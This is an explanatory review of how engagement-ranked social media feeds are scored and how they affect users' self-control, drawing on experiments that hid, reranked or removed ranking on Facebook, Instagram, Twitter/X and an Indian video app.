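# Engagement-ranked social media feeds and self-control: what studies of hiding, limiting and interrupting the feed show

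## Ranked feeds, self-control and the tools meant to help

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X all open on a feed, a stream of posts or videos that the user scrolls through. Most large platforms use an engagement-ranked feed, in which software orders posts by what a model predicts each user will watch, click, like or share. Many people find it hard to use such a feed only as much as they mean to. A student might open Facebook to message a friend, notice a video in the news feed, scroll through a few more posts, and close the tab without writing the message. Oxford students described similar experiences to Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2020) in the Facebook experiment reported in *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'*. They went to the site to do one thing, saw a page full of other things, and forgot what they had come for.

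To find out how far the feed is responsible for lapses in self-control, researchers have reordered, hidden, interrupted or blocked it, or capped the time people may spend on it, and watched what people did. Understanding these experiments requires knowing how platforms rank posts, what psychologists mean by self-control, and what the available tools are supposed to do.

### How a platform ranks a feed

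A platform holds far more posts than anyone could view, so its software begins by gathering candidates. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the code that X made public in 2023, reports that X gathers roughly 1,500 posts each time a user's feed loads, about half from accounts the user follows and half from elsewhere. Instagram also mixes posts from followed accounts with recommendations. Its earlier rounds of scoring narrow the pool to a few hundred posts, which the last round ranks, according to Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Baseline and Incremental*, a paper by engineers at Meta, Instagram's owner.

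For every candidate a model then predicts several things the user might do: like it, comment on it, share it, spend so many seconds on it. LinkedIn's list includes "long dwell", which means staying on a post beyond a set time that depends on the type of post, as *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) explains. The predictions have to become a single number before anything can be sorted, and the usual method is a weighted sum:

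score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the prediction for one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action; weights can be negative. Engineers call the whole formula a value model. Instagram's working version also multiplies some groups of terms, which Chen and colleagues set aside. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommendation, reproduces a simplified formula in which a probable share counts ten times as much as a probable like, and probable clickbait counts against a post.

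The weights matter a good deal, as two posts with invented numbers show. One is a friend's holiday photo, which the user is fairly likely to like and may well comment on. The other is a stranger's video, which the user will probably watch for a long time but not like or comment on. A like and a long watch each have a weight of 1, and only the weight on comments changes.

| Invented example | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a long watch | Score if comments weigh 10 | Score if comments weigh 3 |
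|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| Stranger's video | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

With a comment weight of 10, the photo scores 0.30 + (10 × 0.10) + 0.20 = 1.50 and ranks first. At any comment weight below 3.75, such as 3, the video ranks first, even though the posts and the user are the same. Platforms do make changes like this. For example, X cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026.

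Meta tunes Instagram's ranking weights against a few headline metrics, using an automated search that tries settings on live traffic. Chen and colleagues describe sessions and daily active users as the company's core measures of visiting and retention, and they note that Meta can deploy a new term in the formula within hours. The software sorts the scored posts and applies some further rules, such as breaking up a run of posts by one creator, before it serves the feed.

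The user's next actions become training data. LinkedIn first trains its ranking model on three weeks of feed data, then updates it daily. The predictions therefore depend heavily on the user's past behavior. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer has liked things before, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. None of these published descriptions includes the student's reason for opening the site, a message to a friend, among the predicted actions.

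The older alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched to ranking posts by predicted engagement in 2016 and Reddit did so in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which also lists Facebook and LinkedIn among the platforms that switched.

Infinite scroll and autoplay work alongside the ranking. Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the bottom of the page, so the page never ends, and autoplay starts a video without waiting for a click. In February 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached EU law, naming both features along with push notifications and highly personalised recommendation (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026, *Addictive design on online platforms*).

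### Habit, goal and working memory

A self-control problem here means a gap between the use a person plans or later endorses and their actual use. It does not depend on a set number of minutes. Five unplanned minutes of videos in the middle of writing an essay may be a self-control problem, while watching for a planned hour is not. Such problems are common. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Control in Cyberspace*, cite a survey of smartphone users in which 64% felt they overused their phones and 60% wanted to change their habits. Most of them also said that their attempts to change usually failed, especially when they relied on willpower.

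To explain why, Lyngs and colleagues borrow a dual systems account of behaviour from psychology and neuroscience. System 1 is fast and needs no conscious attention. A cue in the surroundings, or a mood such as boredom, triggers a well-learned habit. System 2 is slow and conscious, and it steers behaviour by the goals and intentions a person is holding in working memory, which has room for only a few things at once. At any moment, cues, habits and goals activate several possible actions to different degrees, and the person takes the most strongly activated one. Self-control in this account means using System 2 to override an impulse that conflicts with something the person values more durably.

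Feeds are troublesome because working memory is limited. A goal can guide behaviour only while it is in working memory, and information competes to enter it. Sudden noises, notifications and striking headlines get in easily because people are sensitive to them, either innately or through learning. Lyngs and colleagues give the example of a student who opens a laptop to write an essay and checks Facebook instead. Opening the laptop may prompt this if the student usually looks at Facebook first. The student may not be thinking of the essay at that moment, so nothing opposes the habit of checking Facebook. Or the student may remember the essay and check Facebook anyway. Once the site is open, posts from the feed fill working memory and push the essay out, and a brief check turns into a long one.

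What neuroscientists call the expected value of control is one proposed explanation for why people check Facebook even with the essay in mind. People exert more conscious control when they see a larger reward in it, when they expect to succeed, and when the payoff is near. With an essay due in two months, the payoff is far away. By contrast, in one restaurant game, diners stack their phones on the table and whoever reaches for one first pays the whole bill. The penalty is large and immediate, and the game would presumably work less well if the loser had to pay ten years later. An older theory held that willpower runs down with use, like fuel, but key experiments failed to replicate and a larger reward could reverse the supposed depletion.

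The essay example is only an illustration, but it fits what the Oxford students said in interviews. They described forgetting why they had opened Facebook, giving in to a short-term pleasure they knew was a waste of time, and opening the site without thinking, often out of boredom. These are recollections, though, and people may be poor judges of what triggered a habit they barely noticed.

Having a self-control problem is different from having a clinical addiction. Researchers have written for years about "Facebook addiction" and "smartphone addiction", focusing on severe cases in which use causes distress or impairs a person's ability to function. But neither of the standard diagnostic manuals, the World Health Organization's ICD-11 and the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5, lists social media addiction as a diagnosis. Researchers rely on questionnaires instead, and their estimates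 vary widely with the questionnaire and the cut-off. For "problematic" Facebook use, Lyngs and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.1%, from a sample chosen to represent American users, and another of 47%, among university students in Malaysia. Economists use "addiction" more loosely, for any good whose use today makes a person want more of it later. The phrase "addictive design" in the TikTok case describes an interface rather than a person's medical condition.

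### Four families of tools

A self-control tool is software that a person installs or switches on to keep their use in line with their own goals. In August 2018, Lyngs and colleagues searched the Google, Apple and Chrome stores for such tools and identified 367 apps and browser extensions, whose features fell into four types. Many tools have features of more than one type, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

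Blocking or removal was the most common approach, present in 74% of the tools. Some tools block a whole site or app, while others remove part of it, such as the news feed or the inbox. On the dual systems account, this works early because the cue that would have triggered the habit never appears, or the habitual action leads nowhere, and nothing on the page crowds out the user's goal. Some blockers add friction, a small obstacle between the user and the blocked content. For example, the Chrome extension Focusly requires users to type a sequence of 46 arrow keys correctly to lift a block. A block that people set up in advance to bind their later behaviour is a commitment device.

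Tracking tools (38%) record and display use, for example with a running timer or a chart of the week. They are meant to help people notice when their use has drifted from what they intended. Tools that advance goals (35%) remind people of the intention itself. Focusbook, for example, asks people why they have opened Facebook and then repeats their answer to them every few minutes. This also works through working memory, by keeping the goal in mind while the distracting posts remain visible.

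The remaining group of tools (22%) rewards or punishes users, giving them more reason to control themselves. The popular app Forest grows a virtual tree and harms it if the user picks up the phone. Timewaste Timer charges users who spend more than an hour a day on Facebook, and a device called Pavlok lets users give themselves electric shocks for visiting sites they have blacklisted.

Lyngs and colleagues matched features to mechanisms by reading the tools' store pages and reasoning from the theory. Researchers can use the matching to see which mechanisms a tool could plausibly act on, but they need an experiment to find out whether it does. Even then, the mechanisms are not easy to separate, since a blocked page may also remind people of their goal.

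Technical limits have also shaped the research. A browser extension can rewrite a web page to remove the feed while leaving messages and events alone. A phone app has little control over how another app looks, so it can usually only block or restrict that app. Of the 139 tools that reduced exposure to distracting options without blocking them outright, 121 were Chrome extensions. People could therefore hide just the feed mainly on a computer, even though many also used social media on a phone.

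In February 2018, Lyngs and colleagues found 50 extensions in the Chrome store advertised as helping with self-control on Facebook. Thirty-six let the user remove or alter distracting elements, and 27 of the 50 hid the news feed. The best known, Newsfeed Eradicator, can replace the posts with a motivational quotation. These counts are good evidence of what developers thought their users wanted, but they don't show whether the extensions worked. Lyngs and colleagues reported that nobody had yet tested whether these interventions eased self-control struggles on Facebook.

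### How to read the experiments

Comparing people who use a tool with people who don't is a bad way to test it. People who install a feed blocker are likely to be those who struggle most, or those most determined to change, and either trait could account for a difference in social media use. Randomly assigning the tool should make the groups alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Small groups can still differ by chance, however. *A Controlled Study of Interventions for Self-Control on Facebook*, the thesis version of the Oxford experiment, reports groups of 15, 14 and 17 students with usable logs, small enough for a few unusual people to shift a result.

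A baseline is a period of measurement before the treatment starts. It lets researchers compare people with their own earlier behaviour, which helps a great deal when one participant spends four minutes a day on Facebook and another nearly three hours. A baseline alone cannot rule out that something else in the meantime, such as exams, caused a change. A study needs a control condition for that, meaning a group that goes through everything except the treatment.

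The control group also matters because participants usually know what a study is about. They may change because someone is watching, or report the improvement they think the researchers hope for. The Oxford team recruited students for a study of "Facebook distraction" and changed the control group's page background from light grey to white, which should have had no effect. That group's scores on a questionnaire about overuse still fell, by about as much as those of the students who got a real intervention. Without a control group, the fall would have looked like an effect of the tools.

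People's estimates of their own device use often correlate poorly with recorded use, so the stronger studies rely on software that logs time or visits. Logs also have faults. The Oxford logger sometimes failed to record when a student left Facebook, producing a visit of more than 24 hours, so the researchers excluded visits longer than an hour (144 out of 120,002) from their analysis of visit length. More seriously, the logger ran in one browser on a laptop, and 96% of the participants also had Facebook on their phones. Such a log can show a fall in use when the use has moved to another device, app or site, which is called displacement. Researchers can measure displacement only if they also track use in those other places.

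Time spent and perceived control, which is how far people say their use matches what they intend, are separate outcomes. Minutes are easier to count, but they are not a good stand-in for perceived control because many users don't want less of everything. They want to scroll less without giving up a university group, or to stay off the site during exams but not in the holidays. Someone whose feed is hidden may spend the same half hour on Facebook writing to friends and be quite satisfied with it, but a log of minutes would show no effect. A tool can also reduce time spent by being so irritating that people leave before they have done what they came to do.

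Perceived control is closer than use to what the user cares about, but it is measured by self-report, which leaves room for wishful answers, as seen with the white background. Measuring both use and perceived control can show when they differ. A tool backfires when it increases the use it was meant to reduce or weakens the control it was meant to support. For example, a block that people feel someone else has imposed on them could shorten their visits but leave them feeling less in control.

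## Why a feed tuned to engagement can override what users meant to do

One objection to blaming the feed for unplanned scrolling is that nobody makes people scroll. If a new ranking keeps users on a site ten minutes longer, they presumably preferred the feed to whatever else they could have done with that time. This reasoning, which economists call revealed preference, infers what people want from what they choose. Platforms rely on it too when they treat a like or a long watch as a sign that the user wants more of the same.

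The objection holds only if people would stand by the choices in question. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who puts out a bowl of potato chips. When a guest eats nearly all of them, the host may conclude, perhaps correctly, that the guest loves chips, and refill the bowl. But the guest may also be hoping, while still eating, that someone will take the bowl away, and the host cannot tell which is true from how much the guest has eaten. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome a refill.

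### Two selves and one stream of posts

Kleinberg and colleagues turned the comparison into a mathematical model. Its user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, which they label System 1 and System 2 without relying on the detailed psychology behind those names. The platform's only goal is to make its users better off, so the pursuit of advertising revenue cannot explain anything that goes wrong. But it can observe only how long people stay, not what the time was worth to them.

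The user views posts or videos one at a time, and System 1 reacts first. With probability p, called "moreishness", the item appeals to System 1, and the user moves straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If the item doesn't appeal to System 1, System 2 decides whether to go on. As long as System 2 is interested, it gets an average value of v from each item. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. With probability 1 − q it has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also takes time, and W is the value of what the user could have done with that time instead.

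A visit therefore has two stages. The user begins with the items that System 2 wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, at a net gain of v − W each. Then System 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to System 1. That takes a further p/(1 − p) items on average, at a loss of W each. Adding the stages together gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

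System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and it correctly predicts what System 1 will do. If a visit would have a negative net value, the user does not open it.

The table uses invented numbers. An item is worth 3 to System 2 while it is interested, and the time is worth 1 elsewhere.

| Invented example | q | p | Items System 2 wants | Items after that | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
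| Starting feed | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 5/6 (0.83) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |

If the feed holds users' interest for longer, the session doubles from 5 items to 10, and the value of the visit doubles too. Making the feed harder to put down also doubles the session, but it halves the value of the visit because the user sits through five unwanted items. A platform that ran an A/B test of both changes, showing different versions to randomly chosen users, would record them as equally successful because each doubled the session.

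When p rises to 0.90, the session is the longest in the table, but the visit is worth almost nothing to the user. Just above 0.91, a visit becomes a net loss and the user gives up the app. Engagement would therefore climb steadily and then drop to zero. This resembles how some very heavy users suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

Engagement can still be a useful guide to what users value. If p is zero and every item is worth about the same, people stay longer only because their interest lasts longer, and the revealed-preference objection is correct. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement remains a nearly ideal guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. The equal-value condition matters because people may also stay longer when each item is less useful. For example, a long series of instructional videos keeps someone on the site longer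 than one short video that would have solved the problem.

Moreishness is not always bad, since the videos that people find hardest to stop watching may also be ones they enjoy. If the average value of an item rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, and the other invented numbers stay the same, the user is best off with p at about 0.55. A session then lasts about 6 items and is worth 11.5 instead of 10. But sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.94, when they last nearly 20 items and are worth nothing.

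To tell these situations apart, a platform needs more than session lengths. It could, for example, survey people about how they feel about the time they just spent. Platforms run such surveys, but *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), a paper on short-video recommendation, notes that the answers are sparse and come from a self-selected group.

The model depends heavily on treating the preferences of System 2, the reflective self, as the person's real ones. A critic could reply that an evening of silly videos is worth having even if people feel a little sheepish about it afterwards. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper on recommender systems and human values, defends the reflective view. It argues that people judge better when they are informed and have time to think, and that many report watching more television than they endorse in retrospect.

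The model also assumes that users open an app only after correctly weighing up the visit, whereas the Oxford students said they often opened Facebook without thinking. And a model can show that engagement and value may diverge, but not how often they do. However, economists have used an experiment with time limits, described later, to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

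### Order, format and content

People who blame "the feed" may mean its order, format or content. Order is which posts come first. Format is how posts are presented, including whether the page ends and whether the posts are text or short videos that play automatically. Content is the posts themselves, such as a friend's holiday photo or a stranger's political rant.

The right remedy depends on which feature of the feed causes the problem. If it is the order of posts, a chronological feed should help. If it is the format, people may get just as stuck in a chronological feed of autoplaying videos. One feature's effect can also depend on another. Autoplay plausibly raises p in the model because carrying on takes no effort, but Kleinberg and colleagues expect its effect to vary with the content, just as an automatic refill matters more for chips than for salad.

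Order and content are especially hard to separate. Nobody reads everything a platform has ranked, so changing the order also changes which posts people see.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) is the most direct comparison of a platform's ranking with its users' stated wishes. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like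 each one on Twitter.

Participants rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, a very small difference. They rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The ranked tweets expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). They left readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, though also slightly happier.

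Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, and use also fell when the experiments in the next section removed ranking. Together with the audit, these results fit the model, because ranking gained the company extra time while barely improving the match with what users said they wanted. But they don't prove that people were scrolling against their will. Participants in the audit slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and Milli and colleagues didn't measure time or self-control. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

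Participants judged tweets one at a time in a shuffled survey, so the format was the same for both feeds. The audit therefore isolates the ranking's choice of posts, which combines order and content.

Milli and colleagues also built a hypothetical feed from stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person rated highest out of about twenty. This feed contained less anger and partisanship, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. Nobody scrolled through this feed, so its effect on time spent scrolling is unknown.

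### Recommending what people say they want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested recommendations based on people's considered wishes. They first asked 898 participants how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would *ideally* want to. They then trained software on the answers to predict both preferences for new people. In the main experiment, 6,488 participants each received one recommended article, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. The "actual" system was more likely to recommend a salacious paternity scandal, while the "ideal" system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips.

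The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the predictions led to different articles. When the recommended article was based on actual preferences, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% when it was based on ideal preferences. Everyone then read their article and rated it on seven-point scales.

| Average rating after reading | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 4.02 | 3.52 |
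| Time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Reading it made me better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |

A system trained on clicks would have learned to recommend the scandal. Each person got a single article with no feed around it, so only the content differed, and the experiment gives good evidence that what people click on can differ from what they judge worthwhile on reflection. However, the loss of enjoyment was real, and some people may have felt that they *ought* to call personal finance time well spent. An experiment with one article also couldn't show whether people would scroll less.

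Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tried something similar in a working feed, YouTube Shorts. Users of their browser extension say what they want to see more of or avoid, and answer questions about particular videos as they scroll. The extension then inserts and removes videos, and simulates viewing behaviour so that YouTube's own ranking adjusts. In a ten-day test with 15 people, some used the full system, while others had to remember to update their preferences and realign the feed themselves. The second group refined their preferences 0.14 times on average, compared with 11.5 times for users of the full system.

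Videos that users wanted made up 49.3% of the feed with the full system and 20.3% without it, and took up 58.7% and 21.0% of watch time, respectively. These shares don't measure total watch time, which could have risen or fallen. Both feeds were an endless run of short videos, but the full system changed the content and also repeatedly prompted people to reflect, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

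What people say they want also depends on how they are asked. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had participants design feeds for the social network Bluesky. Participants' own descriptions often left gaps they had not foreseen, and they preferred the feeds based on a guided interview.

A feed that departs from engagement ranking may also fail to follow users' wishes. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five other versions. Four were meant to reduce political hostility, and the fifth added news posts to improve people's knowledge of current affairs. A browser extension changed the feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers over six months. On average, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.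 Well-being did not change, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The worse experiences came mainly from two versions that added new posts. A version that only reordered posts, promoting constructive ones and demoting toxic ones, had no significant effect on experience. So ranking by something other than engagement doesn't automatically give people a feed they like better. The increase on X also suggests that its ranking was not maximizing the time users spent there.

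Engagement and satisfaction may sometimes rise together. *MTRec* (2025) reports a test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users, where the existing ranking model had learned from clicks. When engineers added an estimate of satisfaction, inferred from behaviour, average viewing time rose by about 7%. The feed may well have improved, since a click is a poor sign that a video was worth watching. But in the table above, measures like viewing time could not distinguish a better feed from one that was harder to stop watching.

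### What a TikTok break does to an intention

The Oxford students complained of forgetting what they had come to do, but none of these studies tested that. Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023), in *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, tested prospective memory, the ability to remember to carry out a planned action, in a laboratory with 60 German speakers aged 19 to 34. Participants judged whether strings of letters were real words. They also had to remember to press a special key whenever the German word for blue, purple or green appeared, which happened 16 times in each round.

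Participants took a ten-minute break between two rounds of a word task. One group rested without a screen, one scrolled through their own Twitter feeds, one watched their own TikTok feeds, and one watched a single ten-minute YouTube video that each person picked from a list of ten. In the TikTok group, accuracy on the colour words fell from 80% before the break to 49% after it. The other groups showed no such drop. The TikTok group still judged ordinary words as accurately as before, so they had probably not just stopped trying.

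The Twitter result suggests that a personalised, endless feed is not enough to produce the effect. Video alone did not produce it either, but the YouTube group had no feed. Chiossi and colleagues suspect that the combination of video and rapid switching between subjects is responsible, but allow that the cause may be something else. TikTok also differed from the other breaks in how it chose the videos and what they contained, so the experiment suggests that format matters but cannot separate its effect from those of selection and content.

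The assignment wasn't fully random. So that people would see a feed already tuned to them, the researchers placed each person in either the rest group or the group for the app they used most. Regular TikTok users may differ from regular Twitter users in ways that affect how they do on the task. Questionnaires about addiction and absent-minded phone use found no significant differences between the groups, but the TikTok group had only 15 people, and effects this large in such small samples often shrink in repeat experiments. The setting was also far from everyday use, because participants opened TikTok when the researchers told them to and took the test straight afterwards. The result is evidence that a short break on TikTok can make people worse at remembering what they intended to do, but it can't show how long this lasts or how often it happens at home.

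Later experiments have mostly found similar results, though none is an exact replication. Barton and Smyth (2025), in *Context-switching in short-form videos*, came closest to isolating one part of the format, switching between videos. Their 45 participants watched short videos with either unlimited or limited switching, or watched none. Prospective memory got worse after unlimited switching and improved after limited switching. The improvement is odd, and practice may explain some of it. Since both video groups watched short videos, the pace of switching seems to matter more than the videos' length. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Swiping Disrupts Switching*, studied a related ability in 72 people. After half an hour of TikTok-style video, participants were worse at using a cue to prepare for the upcoming task.

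*The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* (Zhai, Guo and Wang, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 106 students in the analysis. Half the students watched their usual short-video app for 40 minutes. The rest watched long videos and had to stay on each one for at least ten minutes. Afterwards, the short-video group remembered to press a key at the right moment 47% of the time, against 62% for the long-video group. But the students learned which words or colour to look out for only after watching, so the experiment tested how well they remembered a new intention, not whether watching made them forget an earlier one. Each student also had only four chances to remember, and the researchers excluded anyone who forgot the instruction completely, which may have removed some of the worst affected.

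In a second experiment, 64 students had to remember one word instead of two, much as the student who opens Facebook to message one friend has only one thing to remember. The short-video group scored 51% and the long-video group 60%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a single, simple intention can withstand the effect. They may be right, but the gap had only narrowed from 14 percentage points to 9, and the sample was too small to distinguish a weaker effect from none.

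## Experiments that switch off personalised ranking

If ranking keeps people scrolling longer than they mean to, switching it off should help. Several research teams have tested this in working apps, changing only the rule for choosing and ordering posts and keeping the endless page. Most of the teams were mainly studying politics and also measured use, but their experiments include the largest published tests of how ranking affects the time people spend.

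### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior…*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds in August 2020. They randomly assigned more than 20,000 volunteers on each platform to either the usual ranking or a chronological feed for three months around the presidential election. Meta helped design the experiment, but the academic authors had the final say over what they published.

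People with the usual feed spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American who used it at least monthly, while people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological feed therefore cut daily time by about 21% (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users design themselves, reports reductions of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The volunteers were evidently heavy users, so lighter users might respond differently.

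Some of the lost time went to other apps. Participants could also agree to let the researchers track what they did elsewhere online. Over the whole study, people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok (2.19 hours) and 20% more on YouTube (5.63 hours), as Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports. That is roughly an extra minute and a half a day on TikTok and four minutes on YouTube, both of which recommend videos by predicted engagement. (The same primer gives the fall in time on Facebook and Instagram as 73%, which misreads the comparison with average users.)

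Another experiment in the project left the ranking on but removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds. The time they spent on Facebook fell by only about 5%, presumably because the software had plenty of other posts to promote. Iyer reports no significant move to other platforms.

People can follow hundreds of Facebook pages because the ranking hides most of what those pages post. A chronological feed shows every post from every page and group, along with friends' comments, however often an account posts. Facebook users had not chosen their friends, pages and groups with such a feed in mind. *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election?*, an expert commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that this makes the chronological feed a poor comparison. On Facebook, the chronological feed also contained over two-thirds more material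 from untrustworthy sources, though less incivility.

Someone who had always used a chronological feed would probably follow fewer pages. The experiment therefore measured the effect of losing a ranking that people had come to depend on. They might use a chronological feed differently if they had set it up for themselves. Three months might be long enough to unfollow unwanted pages, but participants knew that the change was temporary and had little reason to do so.

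People who are used to chronological feeds often like them. In *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025), users of Mastodon, a social network whose main feeds are chronological, said they disliked engagement ranking on other platforms. Some still missed having the most relevant posts at the top, and one said that ranking helped with catching up after a long absence. These users had chosen Mastodon, so they are hardly typical.

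### Random posts on an Indian video app

A chronological feed is still personal, because users chose the accounts in it. The experiment in Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) removed those choices as well. It took place on TipTop, a pseudonym for an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. Two million randomly selected users received randomly drawn posts instead of their personalised feeds, while 6 million kept the usual algorithm.

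Time on the platform fell by 35% over a month, or about five minutes a day among active users who watched in Hindi. Users in the control group viewed an average of 247 posts, and those in the treatment group viewed 35 fewer, a fall of 14%.

This change removes more personalisation than a switch to a chronological feed would. A cricket fan on Facebook who switches to newest-first still sees posts from the cricket pages they follow. On TipTop, the same fan gets posts chosen without regard to their interests, such as a devotional song or a clip about a film they have never heard of. TipTop had no good chronological alternative to offer, because its users typically don't follow one another. The 35% fall reflects the loss of all matching between people and posts, including matching that users would want, so it can't be read as the share of viewing that ranking had tricked people into.

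If time on the platform fell by 35% and posts viewed by only 14%, the time spent per post fell by about a quarter (0.65 ÷ 0.86 = 0.76). This calculation is rough, since time on the platform includes more than viewing posts. Users seem to have kept swiping but given up on each post sooner, as people do when they are looking for something better. This suggests that they spent less time on the platform more because the feed was duller than because they had escaped a tempting one.

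Users who had seen the most "toxic" posts (mainly attacks on India's Muslim minority) before the experiment cut their viewing most, by 23%. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, this group also reported spending more time on other platforms. Kalra relied on users' own estimates of that time, which are weaker evidence of displacement than the tracking in the American study.

The Indian experiment was stronger in other respects. The Meta project relied on volunteers who would answer surveys, while TipTop's users had consented through the platform's terms of service, so the sample was not made up of people unusually interested in the research. And because only 1% of users got random posts, creators had no reason to change what they made.

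The difference between a chronological and a random feed matters in practice because the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their feeds that does not rely on profiling the user. On a network built around friends, that version can be chronological. On TikTok, it shows videos that are popular locally or around the world. This is closer to the random feed that TipTop's users got, although popular videos are presumably easier to enjoy than random ones. None of the experiments described here tested TikTok's version.

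### Switching in both directions on X

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and TipTop removed ranking for people who were used to it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also added it for people who had been using a chronological feed. X lets users choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one of the tabs and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and return for a final survey. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one.

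At the end, participants reported whether they were using X less than before. The table gives the share who were using it at least as much.

| Feed before the experiment | Stayed on that feed | Switched to the other feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Ranked | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were about 5 percentage points more likely to keep up their use, and a combined index of their engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching the other way made little difference, with a statistically insignificant fall of 0.06 standard deviations in the index. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being.

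The result may be lopsided partly because the ranked feed changes whom people follow. People who switched to it began following accounts it had shown them, mainly those of conservative activists, and posts from those accounts would then have appeared in their chronological feeds too. The algorithm may therefore have already shaped the chronological feed of someone who has used the ranked feed for years. Turning off the ranking changes the order of the posts and removes recommendations from accounts the person doesn't follow, but they still follow the accounts they found through the ranked feed.

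Users of the two feeds may also have differed from the start. The ranked feed was the default, so everyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that they might also have differed in their desire for control. If some had chosen the chronological feed to limit their scrolling, we would expect their use in particular to rise when ranking returned, but the researchers did not ask them why they had chosen it.

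These results are hard to compare with the 21% fall on Facebook. Participants on X reported their own use, and a question about whether someone uses an app "less than before" can miss a change of several minutes a day. Not all participants kept to their assigned feed, though 85% said they did so always or most of the time. A modest fall in time spent could therefore have gone undetected.

A smaller change to X's ranking did reduce use. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), left the personalised feed on for 1,256 people but moved hostile political posts up or down for ten days. People with less hostile feeds spent a little less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. In the audit of Twitter described earlier, people rated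 political tweets from the ranked feed lower than those from their chronological feed. The users who spent less time on X may well not have missed that time, but this inference combines two studies of different people.

### When only one person's feed changes

In all these experiments, nearly everyone else on the platform kept the ranked feed. People with chronological feeds on Facebook still saw posts that friends had found through the ranking and shared. Milli and colleagues point out that creators also learn which kinds of posts rank well and make more of them, and these posts appear in chronological feeds too. If a country switched off ranking for everybody, the posts themselves might eventually change, which these experiments could not detect.

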